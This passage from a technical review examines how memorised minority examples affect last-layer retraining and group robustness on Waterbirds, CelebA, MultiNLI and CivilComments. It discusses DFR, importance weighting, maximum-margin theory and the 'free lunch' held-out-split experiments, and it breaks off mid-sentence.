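In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for this feature shift in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For each group, they computed the gradient of the group's loss with respect to every convolutional channel, all of which belong to the feature extractor. They then switched off the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients and measured how accuracy changed on the training images. The largest change was 11.96 points for a minority group, which matches 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and 2.15 points for a majority group. Test accuracy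 on the minority groups stayed comparatively stable when they altered these channels. This is consistent with a feature shift, which would produce channels that help on seen minority images but not on new ones.

The flips could also occur simply because minority images are more often borderline, since the prediction for an image that the network barely gets right will flip under almost any disturbance. New minority images should be borderline too, so the stable test accuracy is evidence against this explanation, though flips in opposite directions could cancel out. The network had also only partly memorised the training images. It correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land in training, and 35.7% and 57.0% in testing. These gaps are about 12 points, compared with less than 1.5 points for the majority groups, but most of the network's error on minority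 images was already present in training.

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, ran a similar search on CelebA. For each of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups, they removed neurons one at a time until the network's prediction for that photograph flipped, choosing neurons whose removal would have little effect on the predictions for a reference batch. The blond men needed considerably fewer removals, which could also be because their predictions were already borderline. But when they removed the neurons tied to a single blond man and tested the network on new photographs of other people, worst-group accuracy rose in about 75% of cases, which borderline predictions alone wouldn't explain.

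Nanfack and Belilovsky then built a network designed to confine memorisation to known neurons. They inserted a layer after the third block of a ResNet-50, inside the feature extractor. A fifth of the layer's neurons are active for every example. During training, each example also activates its own fixed, randomly chosen set of the remaining neurons. At test time, they switch off all of these example-specific neurons. Worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 80% with these neurons off, compared with about 45% with them on, which is close to the result of standard training. Memorisation inside the extractor can therefore account for a large loss on the worst group. However, this network was designed to memorise there, and in an ordinary network memorisation may be split differently between the extractor and the last layer.

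### Seen and unseen features in two dimensions

Two of the papers on last-layer retraining plot the features of Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues computed the top two principal components (the directions in which a set of points varies most) of the retraining images' features, then projected the features of both retraining and test images onto them. When the retraining images came from the validation set, the minority groups lay in the same place in the retraining and test data. When they came from the training set, which the extractor had already seen, the minority groups shifted noticeably between the two.

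Nguyen and colleagues trained a feature extractor on half of the Waterbirds training set and drew t-SNE plots of both halves. The minority groups look better separated from the majority groups in the unseen half than in the seen half. The network trains on class labels, not groups, so to fit a seen waterbird on land, it may move that image's features towards those of waterbirds on water, which would blur the groups within a class. This tendency is related to neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards a single point. Nguyen and colleagues conclude only that the features of memorised examples might not represent their group at test time.

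Neither kind of plot is strong evidence alone. Two principal components cover only two of 2,048 dimensions, chosen for how much the features vary along them rather than how well they distinguish the birds. DFR standardises every feature before fitting, so a feature with a small spread can matter as much as one with a large spread. Two clouds of points could therefore coincide in the plot but differ in a direction that the last layer uses, or move apart in a direction that it ignores. A t-SNE plot distorts the distances between clusters, so a gap in the plot does not necessarily mean that a linear classifier could separate the groups more easily. The samples are also small, since a random half of the training set contains about 28 waterbirds on land.

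### Training the extractor without minority groups

The strongest test measures accuracy instead. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training set, trained the extractor on the rest, and then fitted the last layer on a group-balanced subset of the full training set. That subset had as many minority examples as in ordinary DFR on seen data, drawn from the same pool, but the extractor had not trained on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

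| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, all groups | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 55.6 ± 0.6 |
| Standard training, no minority groups | 31.9 ± 3.6 | 21.7 ± 3.2 | 66.0 ± 1.6 | 8.4 ± 4.9 |
| DFR on training data, minority seen | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 71.5 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 1.3 |
| DFR on training data, minority unseen | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 0.6 | 66.5 ± 0.7 |
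| DFR on validation data | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |

Training the extractor without the minority examples raised worst-group accuracy by 8.3 points on CelebA, 1.5 on MultiNLI and 8.5 on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues write in the caption to these results that the method did better on all four datasets, but on Waterbirds accuracy was 0.3 points lower, well within the variation between runs.

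The Waterbirds exception is awkward for the paper, which plots the shift on that dataset and uses the shift to explain the weaker result there with seen data. Removing the minority groups made the shift disappear from the plot but did not raise worst-group accuracy. The removal did change the last layer, since average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.3%, about the same as with validation data.

The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the missing gain. The first is that removing the minority images also removed useful training data. Training on these 240 images raised the standard network's worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 74.9%, so the network did more than memorise them. Some of that increase may come from a better last layer, which DFR would supply anyway, but some may come from better features. In that case, training the extractor without these images would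 avoid the shift but produce poorer features, and on Waterbirds the two effects could roughly cancel. The second explanation is that the shift does DFR little harm on this dataset, and that the 2.7-point lead of validation data comes mostly from its larger number of minority images.

CelebA gives the clearest support for the feature-shift argument. Only the 1,387 blond men, less than 1% of the training set, were removed from the extractor's training data, so the extractor lost very little else. Worst-group accuracy then matched that of DFR on validation data to within the variation between runs. The extractor had still seen the other photographs in the retraining subset, which suggests that seen examples from the larger groups do little harm and that the harm comes mainly from the smallest group, as the memorisation account predicts.

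On MultiNLI, the gain closes about half the gap between seen and validation data. Standard training on this dataset reached the same worst-group accuracy with and without the minority groups. If the same group was the worst in both cases, training on its examples taught the network almost nothing that carried over to new ones, which would also be expected if the network had memorised them.

The CivilComments result is much harder to interpret. The reduced training set kept only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that mention none. Going by the merged group counts, that discards 38% of the data, compared with 5% on Waterbirds. Most of the discarded comments are the 90,337 non-toxic ones that mention an identity. That group is five times the size of the toxic group that was kept, so these are hardly rare exceptions that a network would have to memorise. The removal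 also turned identity mentions from a weak cue for toxicity into a perfect one. In the full training set, 58% of toxic comments and 38% of non-toxic comments mention an identity, while in the reduced set 100% and 0% do. Because the extractor's training data changed this much, the 8.5-point gain can't be credited to unseen minority examples alone.

On all four datasets, the gain might come from the extractor itself and not from a better match between retraining and test features, since training without the minority groups doesn't push an extractor to develop features for memorising them. The validation results count against this explanation. They come from an extractor that did train on the minority groups, yet they are at least as good as the no-minority results on three datasets and within the variation between runs on CelebA. Whatever that extractor memorised, its features still work well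 on new examples when the last layer is fitted on examples the extractor didn't train on. One could settle the matter by training a single extractor with half of the minority examples, then fitting one last layer on that half and another on the half left out, using the same majority examples for both.

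## Why balancing seen data can leave the spurious feature in place

A last layer retrained on a group-balanced set of Waterbirds images can still rely on the background if the network has already trained on those images. The background doesn't predict the label in the balanced set, but the layer can fit the minority images through a memorised feature and use the background for the rest.

### Fine-tuning the old last layer

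Suppose first that the engineer keeps the old last layer and continues training it on the seen images. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and ignore the constant b, so that the last layer is a single weight vector w. An example's margin is z = y w·h(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The layer gives the right label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the logistic loss is −log p. For an example with weight ω, a step of gradient descent with step size η adds this to w:

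η ω (1 − p) y h(x)

An example's influence therefore scales with 1 − p, the probability that the layer still gives to the wrong label.

In Waterbirds, landbirds on land outnumber the 56 waterbirds on land by about 62.5 to 1, so example reweighting must give each waterbird image a weight of 62.5 for the two groups to count equally. Suppose the network has memorised one of these waterbird images and gives it p = 0.999. The image then contributes 62.5 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.0625. An unseen waterbird on land with p = 0.3 contributes 0.7 without any reweighting, about 11 times as much. The seen image would need a weight of 700 to match it.

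The weights balance the two groups. If the network also gives every landbird on land p = 0.999, each group contributes about 3.5 in total. Both totals are small because the network has already fitted both groups, whereas 56 unseen images at p = 0.3 would contribute 39.2.

These probabilities are only illustrative. A network that has memorised less leaves more error to correct. For example, the ResNet-50 that You and colleagues studied still misclassified 30% of the waterbirds on land that it had already seen, and those images would have a large gradient. An engineer can also offset small gradients with a larger step size or a longer run. Neither would help if the gradients led to the wrong weights, which can happen when a last layer is trained from scratch.

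### A new last layer on three features

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Each image has a core feature, a spurious feature and a memorised feature. After multiplication by the label, their values are:

- (k, 1, 0) for a majority example;
- (k, −1, m) for a seen minority example;
- (k, −1, 0) for an unseen minority example.

Here k is the strength of the core feature relative to the spurious one, and m is the strength of the memorised feature. The extractor produces the memorised feature only for minority images it has trained on.

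Many weight vectors classify all the retraining examples correctly. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1. On seen data it solves this problem:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + w₃²
subject to k w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and k w₁ − w₂ + m w₃ ≥ 1.

On held-out data the second condition loses the term m w₃. With k = 0.5 and m = 2, the solutions are as follows.

| Retraining data | Weights (core, spurious, memorised) | Majority margin | Seen minority margin | Unseen minority margin |
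|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Held-out | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layer fitted on seen data classifies every retraining example correctly and every new minority example wrongly. The weights (2, 0, 0) also fit the seen data with a margin of 1, but their squared length is 4, compared with 4/3 for the solution that uses all three features. The problem doesn't depend on the number of examples in each group, so balancing the groups can't change the solution.

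Gradient descent initially moves in a different direction from this solution. At w = 0, every example has p = 0.5, so if the groups are balanced, their contributions to the spurious weight cancel and the first step is in the direction (1, 0, 2). Weights in this direction ignore the spurious feature and classify unseen minority examples correctly. But they give seen minority examples nine times the margin of majority examples, because the memorised feature helps only the minority. The minority's gradient therefore shrinks first, and reducing the remaining loss on majority examples raises the spurious weight.

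### How strong the core feature must be

Let c = k w₁ be the part of the majority margin that comes from the core feature. At the minimum both conditions hold with equality, so w₂ = 1 − c and w₃ = 2(1 − c)/m. The squared length is then

c²/k² + (1 − c)² (1 + 4/m²),

which is smallest when c/(1 − c) = k² (m² + 4)/m². An unseen minority example has a margin of c − w₂ = 2c − 1, so the layer classifies it correctly when c is above one half. Seen data are therefore enough when

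k² > m² / (m² + 4).

The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, gives a different condition. The quantity to minimise becomes c/k + (1 − c)(1 + 2/m). This is a straight line in c, so the minimum is at one end, either c = 0 or c = 1. The layer uses only the core feature when

k > m / (m + 2).

| Strength of memorised feature, m | Core strength needed under ℓ2 | Core strength needed under ℓ1 |
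|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The ℓ1 threshold is always lower than the ℓ2 threshold, so ℓ1 can classify unseen minority examples correctly in some cases where ℓ2 gets them wrong. With m = 2 and k = 0.6, the ℓ2 solution gives these examples a margin of about −0.16, while the ℓ1 solution uses only the core feature and gives them a margin of 1. The original example, with k = 0.5, is an exact tie under ℓ1. Below the ℓ1 threshold, ℓ1 does more harm than ℓ2 because it drops the core feature, and the unseen minority margin falls to −1. Even above its own threshold, ℓ2 keeps some weight on the spurious feature, so it tolerates less noise in a new image.

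The example assumes that all seen minority images share one memorised feature. If each of n images has its own, the layer needs n separate weights to fit them, and m² in the ℓ2 condition becomes m²/n. With m = 2 and 56 images, the core strength needed falls from 0.71 to 0.13. Memorising images one by one is therefore much less efficient than using a shared feature, unless the per-image features are very strong, and its efficiency falls further as minority images are added.

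DFR also standardises its features before fitting. In this noise-free example, standardising on balanced groups would change k to 1 and m to √2, and seen data would be enough under either norm. Real features also vary within a class, which adds to their standard deviation. So k can remain well below 1 after standardising if the core feature is noisier than the spurious one.

### Why group weights leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged

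Unpenalised logistic regression doesn't ask for the maximum margin, but gradient descent leads there. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for data that a linear classifier can separate without error. After t steps with a small enough step size, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. On separable data, enlarging the weights always lowers the loss further, so their length grows without limit. As it grows, the loss e^(−z) of the examples with the smallest margins comes to dominate the total. Those examples alone then determine the direction of w.

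The result holds from any starting point, so without a penalty, a fine-tuned last layer and a new one end up pointing in the same direction, although they may take very different amounts of time. Soudry and colleagues note that the result also covers the last layer of a network whose features are fixed and separable. Last-layer retraining keeps the features fixed. Separability is easy to achieve on Waterbirds because the balanced seen subset has far fewer images than features, and a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of fewer points than features. On CelebA, the balanced seen subset has more images than features, so separability is not guaranteed.

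Weighting the examples does not change the maximum-margin solution. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simple explanation in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the example three times, and copies add no new conditions to the maximum-margin problem. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) treat this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to Wang and colleagues, that treatment also covers non-linear networks under separability assumptions.

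For a well-fitted example with weight ω and margin z, the weighted loss is about ω e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − ln ω)). A weight of 62.5 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.1, whatever the margin is. That reduction is large when margins are around 5 but very small when they are around 500.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) had already reported the fading in whole networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted the classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), that number no longer correlated with the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed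 only in their random seed. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, but it gives no sign that the weights still mattered.

Byrd and Lipton also tested whether the weights had little effect only because cats and dogs are distinct enough for a single classifier to be right under any weighting. They flipped 5% of the labels, so that the true classes overlapped but the network could still fit every training image. The weights again had little effect. Results were similar for BERT fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

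### Subsampling compared with upweighting

Upweighting and subsampling can give groups the same total influence, and earlier work on imbalanced data had found upweighting at least as good as subsampling. Byrd and Lipton found that the two methods differ in networks that fit their training data. When they removed part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo this.

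*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found the same contrast for groups. With upweighting, networks large enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group error above 60% on CelebA, and the best such network on Waterbirds had 42.4%. Large networks trained on group-balanced subsets had a worst-group error of 15.1% on CelebA. Their average error was 11.1%, slightly below the 11.3% of the best small upweighted network.

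The paper's linear model explains the difference. In it, the penalty for relying on the core feature grows with n, and the penalty for relying on the spurious feature grows with n_min. Upweighting changes neither number. Subsampling Waterbirds to equal groups cuts n from 4,795 to 224 and n_min from 240 to 112, so n falls from about 20 times n_min to twice n_min. This makes the penalty for relying on the core feature much smaller relative to the penalty for relying on the spurious one.

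Subsampling has no effect in the three-feature example, because the core feature there has no noise and no majority example needs to be memorised. The two models describe different problems. Subsampling removes majority examples that lead the classifier to rely on the spurious feature, but it keeps every image in the smallest group, along with any memorised features the extractor gives those images. Only unseen minority examples avoid the problem of memorised features. This could be why DFR gains so much from balanced seen data and still does better with balanced held-out data.

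The experimental success of subsampling doesn't show that seen data are safe for retraining. In the paper's CelebA experiment, the whole network was trained on the balanced subset, whereas DFR trains its extractor on all the data and balances only afterwards. In the Waterbirds experiment, the extractor had never been trained on the retraining images. The paper also acknowledges that its model favors the spurious feature by making it less noisy, and that in real data the spurious feature might be favored for another reason, such as the core feature being more complex.

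### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues blame the loss function for the disappearing weights. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, so any fixed weight eventually becomes negligible. They replace this tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/z. Gradient descent on separable data then converges to the direction w of unit length that gives every example a positive margin and minimises

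Σ ωᵢ / zᵢ^α,

where zᵢ is the margin of example i and α sets how fast the loss falls. This direction depends on the weights however long training lasts, and examples with larger weights get larger margins.

Wang and colleagues' theorems concern a rare class, not a spurious feature. If one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, the usual correction is to weight the rare class by τ. They prove that the 1/z loss achieves low error with a weight of about τ³. The cube arises because a weight of τ doesn't keep the gradients of the two classes balanced throughout training. In the same setting, the maximum-margin solution has an error of at least one eighth once the imbalance is severe enough.

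The three-feature example has a similar requirement. With k = 0.5 and m = 2, an unseen minority example gets a positive margin only if the seen minority's margin is more than three times the majority's. Under the 1/z loss, this happens only if the minority group's total weight is more than 5.4 times the majority's, whereas balancing makes the two equal. A heavier tail therefore makes weights effective again, but weights that only balance the groups may still be too small when the minority examples are seen.

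Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, with 33 examples in the smallest group, until it fitted every training photograph. They tested it on equal numbers from all four groups. With the heavier-tailed loss, weighting raised accuracy and squaring the weights raised it further. With the standard loss, squaring made little difference. Ordinary training on a group-balanced subset was still a strong baseline. These experiments trained the whole network, so they do not show whether the heavier-tailed loss would help a last layer fitted to features that already contain memorised information.

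### Limited training and regularisation

The maximum-margin argument applies to a limit that training may never approach. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of gradient descent steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. When they trained a network on small photographs, going from 50 to 4,000 epochs cut the training loss from 0.1 to 0.00003 but only doubled the length of the last layer's weights. Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers were similarly slow to converge.

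The optimiser matters too. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that variable step sizes can speed up convergence. Soudry and colleagues give an example in which Adam, a widely used optimiser, converges to a different direction from gradient descent.

Ordinary training runs often stop while the importance weights still have an effect. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their influence. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping improved weighted training with both losses. Weights can therefore help in practice, but how much depends on when training stops.

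An ℓ2 penalty has a comparable effect because it keeps the model's weights from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the influence of example weights. Dropout did not; it switches off random units during training but doesn't penalise large weights. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the ℓ2 penalty then determines how much the example weights count, although the two settings have no obvious connection.

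The three-feature example shows how strong the penalty might have to be. Again take k = 0.5 and m = 2, and add an ℓ2 penalty to the logistic loss:

- If the majority group has 62.5 times the total weight of the minority group, the layer misclassifies unseen minority examples at every penalty strength.
- If the groups have equal total weight, it classifies them correctly only when the penalty is strong enough to hold p for majority examples below about 0.59.
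- If the minority group has 62.5 times the total weight of the majority group, that limit rises to about 0.91.

Balancing therefore helps under a strong penalty, even with seen data, but the benefit disappears as the penalty weakens. Giving the minority more than equal weight widens the range of penalties that work.

DFR doesn't reach the maximum-margin limit either, because its ℓ1 penalty doesn't shrink to zero. Soudry and colleagues point out that such a penalty generally gives a different solution. The results also suggest that the worst case is uncommon on the image datasets. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR on seen data achieved more than 80% of the gain that it achieved on held-out data, which would be surprising if its last layer misclassified most new minority images.

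The ℓ1 penalty is also useful on held-out data, for a reason the three-feature example leaves out. The balanced validation subset of Waterbirds has fewer images than features, so an unpenalised last layer can memorise the images. Retraining on unseen data prevents the layer from exploiting what the extractor memorised, but doesn't stop it from overfitting. Kirichenko and colleagues tested removing the penalty only on validation data. If the example describes real networks, removing it could reduce worst-group accuracy more when the layer is retrained on seen data, where ℓ1 also discourages the layer from using features the extractor has memorised.

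## Whether unseen data help when the groups are still unbalanced

Holding out a random part of the training set provides unseen examples, but their groups are as unbalanced as before. A random twentieth of the Waterbirds training set has about 240 images, of which about three show waterbirds on land. Retraining the last layer on such a split tests whether unseen data help without group balancing. DFR doesn't test this, because it balances the groups whichever data it uses.

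In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) ran this test and reported gains of up to 17 points. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, later re-examined the result and attributed most of the gain to other causes.

### The "free lunch" experiment

LaBonte and colleagues asked how to make the best use of a fixed training set when there is no separate data for retraining. They compared two procedures:

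- class-balanced standard training on the whole training set;
- class-balanced standard training on a random 95% of it, followed by class-balanced last-layer retraining on the other 5%.

They balanced the classes by upsampling. For each example in a training batch, they picked a label uniformly at random, then a random example with that label. This requires class labels but no group labels. They also fixed all settings in advance, so they didn't need group labels for tuning.

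The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. For the last two rows, half of the validation set was added to the training set before the training set was split.

| Data and procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, standard training on all of it | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
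| Training set, 95/5 split with retraining | 72.4 ± 3.5 | 74.1 ± 2.1 | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |
| Both sets, standard training on all data | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| Both sets, 95/5 split with retraining | 83.1 ± 2.7 | 71.3 ± 3.2 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 65.6 ± 2.4 |

LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because the improvement requires no extra data or annotations. In an earlier workshop version, *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar described it as "surprising and unexplained", since both parts of the split have the same group imbalance.

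The gain is large and consistent only on CivilComments. On CelebA it is 7.8 points with the training set alone and 4.1 points with the added validation data, less than the baseline's standard deviation. LaBonte and colleagues also count Waterbirds as a success, but accuracy there barely changes in these results. The claim of 17 points seems to come from a second set of results in the same paper, which takes the best of four splits and where retraining reaches 77.9% on CivilComments, 17.7 points above standard training. The 95/5 split in the table gives a gain of 20.5 points.

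On MultiNLI, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the feature extractor needed the data it lost. As support, they note that adding validation data to standard training raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 69.2%, about half of the way to the 70.8% they obtained with DFR. On a poster about the work, they advise collecting more data in such a case.

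However, that rise is smaller than the variation between runs, and another result in the paper counts against the explanation. Class-balanced retraining still reached only 64.7% when the extractor trained on the whole training set and the last layer trained on 41,231 pairs from the validation set, about four times as many as a 5% split provides. This suggests that the problem was in the retraining data. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so balancing them does nothing for its small groups.

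### Unseen data with and without balancing

Other experiments in the same paper separate the effect of unseen data from the effect of balance more clearly. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks on the full training set without balancing, then retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, with and without class balancing. The table below shows worst-group accuracy. The percentage in brackets is the smallest training group's share of the data after any balancing, calculated from the group counts.

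| Dataset | Standard training | Retrained, no balancing | Retrained, class-balanced | Retrained, group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4 (1%) | 87.5 (11%) | 92.3 (25%) | 92.4 (25%) |
| CelebA | 44.1 (1%) | 45.4 (1%) | 71.1 (3%) | 87.0 (25%) |
| CivilComments | 63.8 (5%) | 54.7 (5%) | 78.4 (21%) | 81.8 (25%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 (1%) | 64.5 (1%) | 64.7 (1%) | 70.8 (17%) |

(The last column starts from extractors trained with class balancing. Switching to such extractors changed the class-balanced results by at most 2.6 points.)

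On CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the validation set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set, and retraining on it without balancing gave no clear gain. The score on CivilComments fell by nine points, but this may be noise, since both scores there vary by about six points between runs. Waterbirds improved by 15 points without balancing because its validation set is more balanced than its training set.

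Class balancing evens out the groups more in some datasets than in others. On CivilComments it almost balances them, because each class contains a substantial share of both its groups. On the Waterbirds validation set it balances them exactly. In both cases, class-balanced retraining comes close to group-balanced retraining. On CelebA, blond men are still only 3% of the data after class balancing, and class-balanced retraining is 16 points behind group-balanced retraining. It still gains 26 points over retraining without balancing, though part of that gain may come from a general shift towards predicting "blond", as with class weights in DFR.

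LaBonte and colleagues also started with a group-balanced held-out set and replaced worst-group examples with others from the same class, which kept the set's size and class balance fixed. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 photographs from each group and gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Accuracy fell to 78.2% with 23 blond men and 161 blond women, and to 61.1% with about two blond men. On CivilComments, the same range of changes moved worst-group accuracy by less than one point, from 75.3% to 76.1%.

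Worst-group accuracy fell furthest on Waterbirds. With the fewest worst-group images, retraining the last layer only on unseen images reached 53.5%, compared with 72.4% for standard training. LaBonte and colleagues warn that these sets held fewer than ten worst-group images, too few for consistent results. The drop still illustrates how retraining on unseen data can do harm when it replaces a last layer trained on many more minority images.

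### Varying the group ratio in both stages

After rejecting an explanation based on feature collapse and large margins, Hill and colleagues tested whether group balance could explain the success of last-layer retraining. They trained networks on data with group ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and separately varied the held-out set's ratio over the same values. They set the ratios by removing examples, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. The held-out set came from a random fifth of the training set on Waterbirds and from half of the validation set on the other datasets.

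The standard-training baseline also received the held-out data, so retraining couldn't gain an advantage simply by using more data.

Retraining clearly improved on standard training only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. Retraining on data with a given ratio reached roughly the same worst-group accuracy as standard training on data with that ratio, and the match was closest on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the image experiments with Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50.

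On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that the best mix for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

For each held-out ratio, they calculated the correlation coefficient between the worst-group accuracy of retraining and that of standard training. The last column gives the average of the other five.

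| Held-out group ratio | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.932 |
| CelebA | 0.793 | 0.929 | 0.348 | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.745 |
| CivilComments | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MultiNLI | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.795 |

CelebA's results are the least regular. The correlation drops to 0.348 at a ratio of 0.2 but is 0.929 and 0.820 at the neighbouring ratios. The group-balance explanation does not predict a drop at that one point, so it may be noise. Each experiment used only three random seeds, and CelebA's smallest group has few test photographs. With only five ratios to compare, one unusual result can change a coefficient considerably.

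The coefficients are also weaker evidence than they look. A correlation measures whether two accuracies rise and fall together, so it would be exactly 1 even if retraining were ten points better than standard training at every ratio. The evidence that retraining brings no gain at equal ratios comes from comparing the accuracies themselves. The layout suggests that each coefficient holds the held-out ratio fixed and varies only the balance of the extractor's training data. If so, a high coefficient would mean that this balance still matters after retraining.

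Keeping the amount of data fixed leaves very few images for retraining on Waterbirds. The held-out fifth has only about 11 waterbirds on land, so a group-balanced set can have at most about 44 images. If the total is the same at every ratio, the set with a ratio of 0.05 has about one image from each minority group. Retraining on so few images could easily fail for reasons that have little to do with their balance. The text datasets have far more minority examples, so their results are better evidence.

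### Why the earlier baseline was weak

Hill and colleagues then returned to the benchmark datasets with their usual group ratios. They compared standard training on all the data with retraining on a held-out set that had the same group ratio. When neither stage used class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than one standard deviation on each of the four datasets. On MultiNLI, standard training did better than every form of retraining they tried.

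This leaves the gains of the "free lunch" experiment to explain. Hill and colleagues argue that LaBonte and colleagues had compared retraining with a weak baseline, because upsampling is a poor way to balance the classes in standard training on CelebA and CivilComments. The evidence comes from LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, who compared upsampling with two alternatives:

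- Upweighting is example reweighting by class. The smaller class gets a weight equal to the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.71 on CelebA and 7.85 on CivilComments.
- Subsetting is subsampling to equal classes, done once before training.

Upsampling and upweighting both give the classes equal influence in expectation. With either method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without class balancing. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class. On CelebA, upsampling draws each photograph of a blond person 5.71 times as often as each photograph of anyone else, so the network trains repeatedly on the same 1,387 photographs of blond men. Stopping training early seemed to prevent the collapse, but only with careful tuning.

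Subsetting avoids this repetition. On CelebA it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds it does harm because the larger class, landbirds, also has a small minority group. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water.

The same paper proposes a compromise called mixture balancing, which discards only some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to make up the difference. This did better than the other three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it reduced the collapse but didn't match subsetting. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, adds that the method works better with larger networks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% with a network of 3.4 million parameters to 81.1% with one of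 88 million. Zhang co-authored both papers and draws on the same experiments, so the thesis isn't independent support for their conclusions.

The weak-baseline explanation fits the 2023 results on CivilComments well, since standard training reached 60.2% with upsampling and 63.8% without balancing. It fits the CelebA results less well. Upsampling raised the baseline there from 44.1% to 66.3%, so the baseline had not collapsed in those runs. It could still have been weak compared with subsetting, which was the best way to balance standard training on CelebA in Hill and colleagues' experiments. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues saw a worse collapse on CelebA than in the 2023 paper and attribute the difference to training three times as long.

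For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues instead attribute the 92.6% that LaBonte and colleagues reported for class-balanced retraining to the better-balanced validation set. This explains the result on validation data. It would not explain a gain from a random split of the training set, but the 95/5 comparison on the training set alone showed no such gain.

### What retraining on unseen data can still do

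Class-balanced retraining can repair a network first trained with a poor balancing method. On CelebA, standard training with upweighting gave very low worst-group accuracy. Class-balanced retraining on held-out photographs raised that network's accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best result from class-balanced standard training. Hill and colleagues found similar recoveries with all three balancing methods in the retraining stage, including the two that collapse when used to train the whole network.

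They attribute the difference to the fixed features. Retraining changes only a linear classifier, so repeated examples can't distort the rest of the network. The earlier experiments by LaBonte and colleagues also suggest that balancing the first stage is optional. Class-balanced retraining on the validation set reached 71.1% on CelebA and 78.4% on CivilComments after an unbalanced first stage, compared with 73.7% and 80.4% after a balanced one. Skipping first-stage balancing could save considerable work when someone else has already trained a large network.

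Three combinations did better than every version of standard training by at least one standard deviation:

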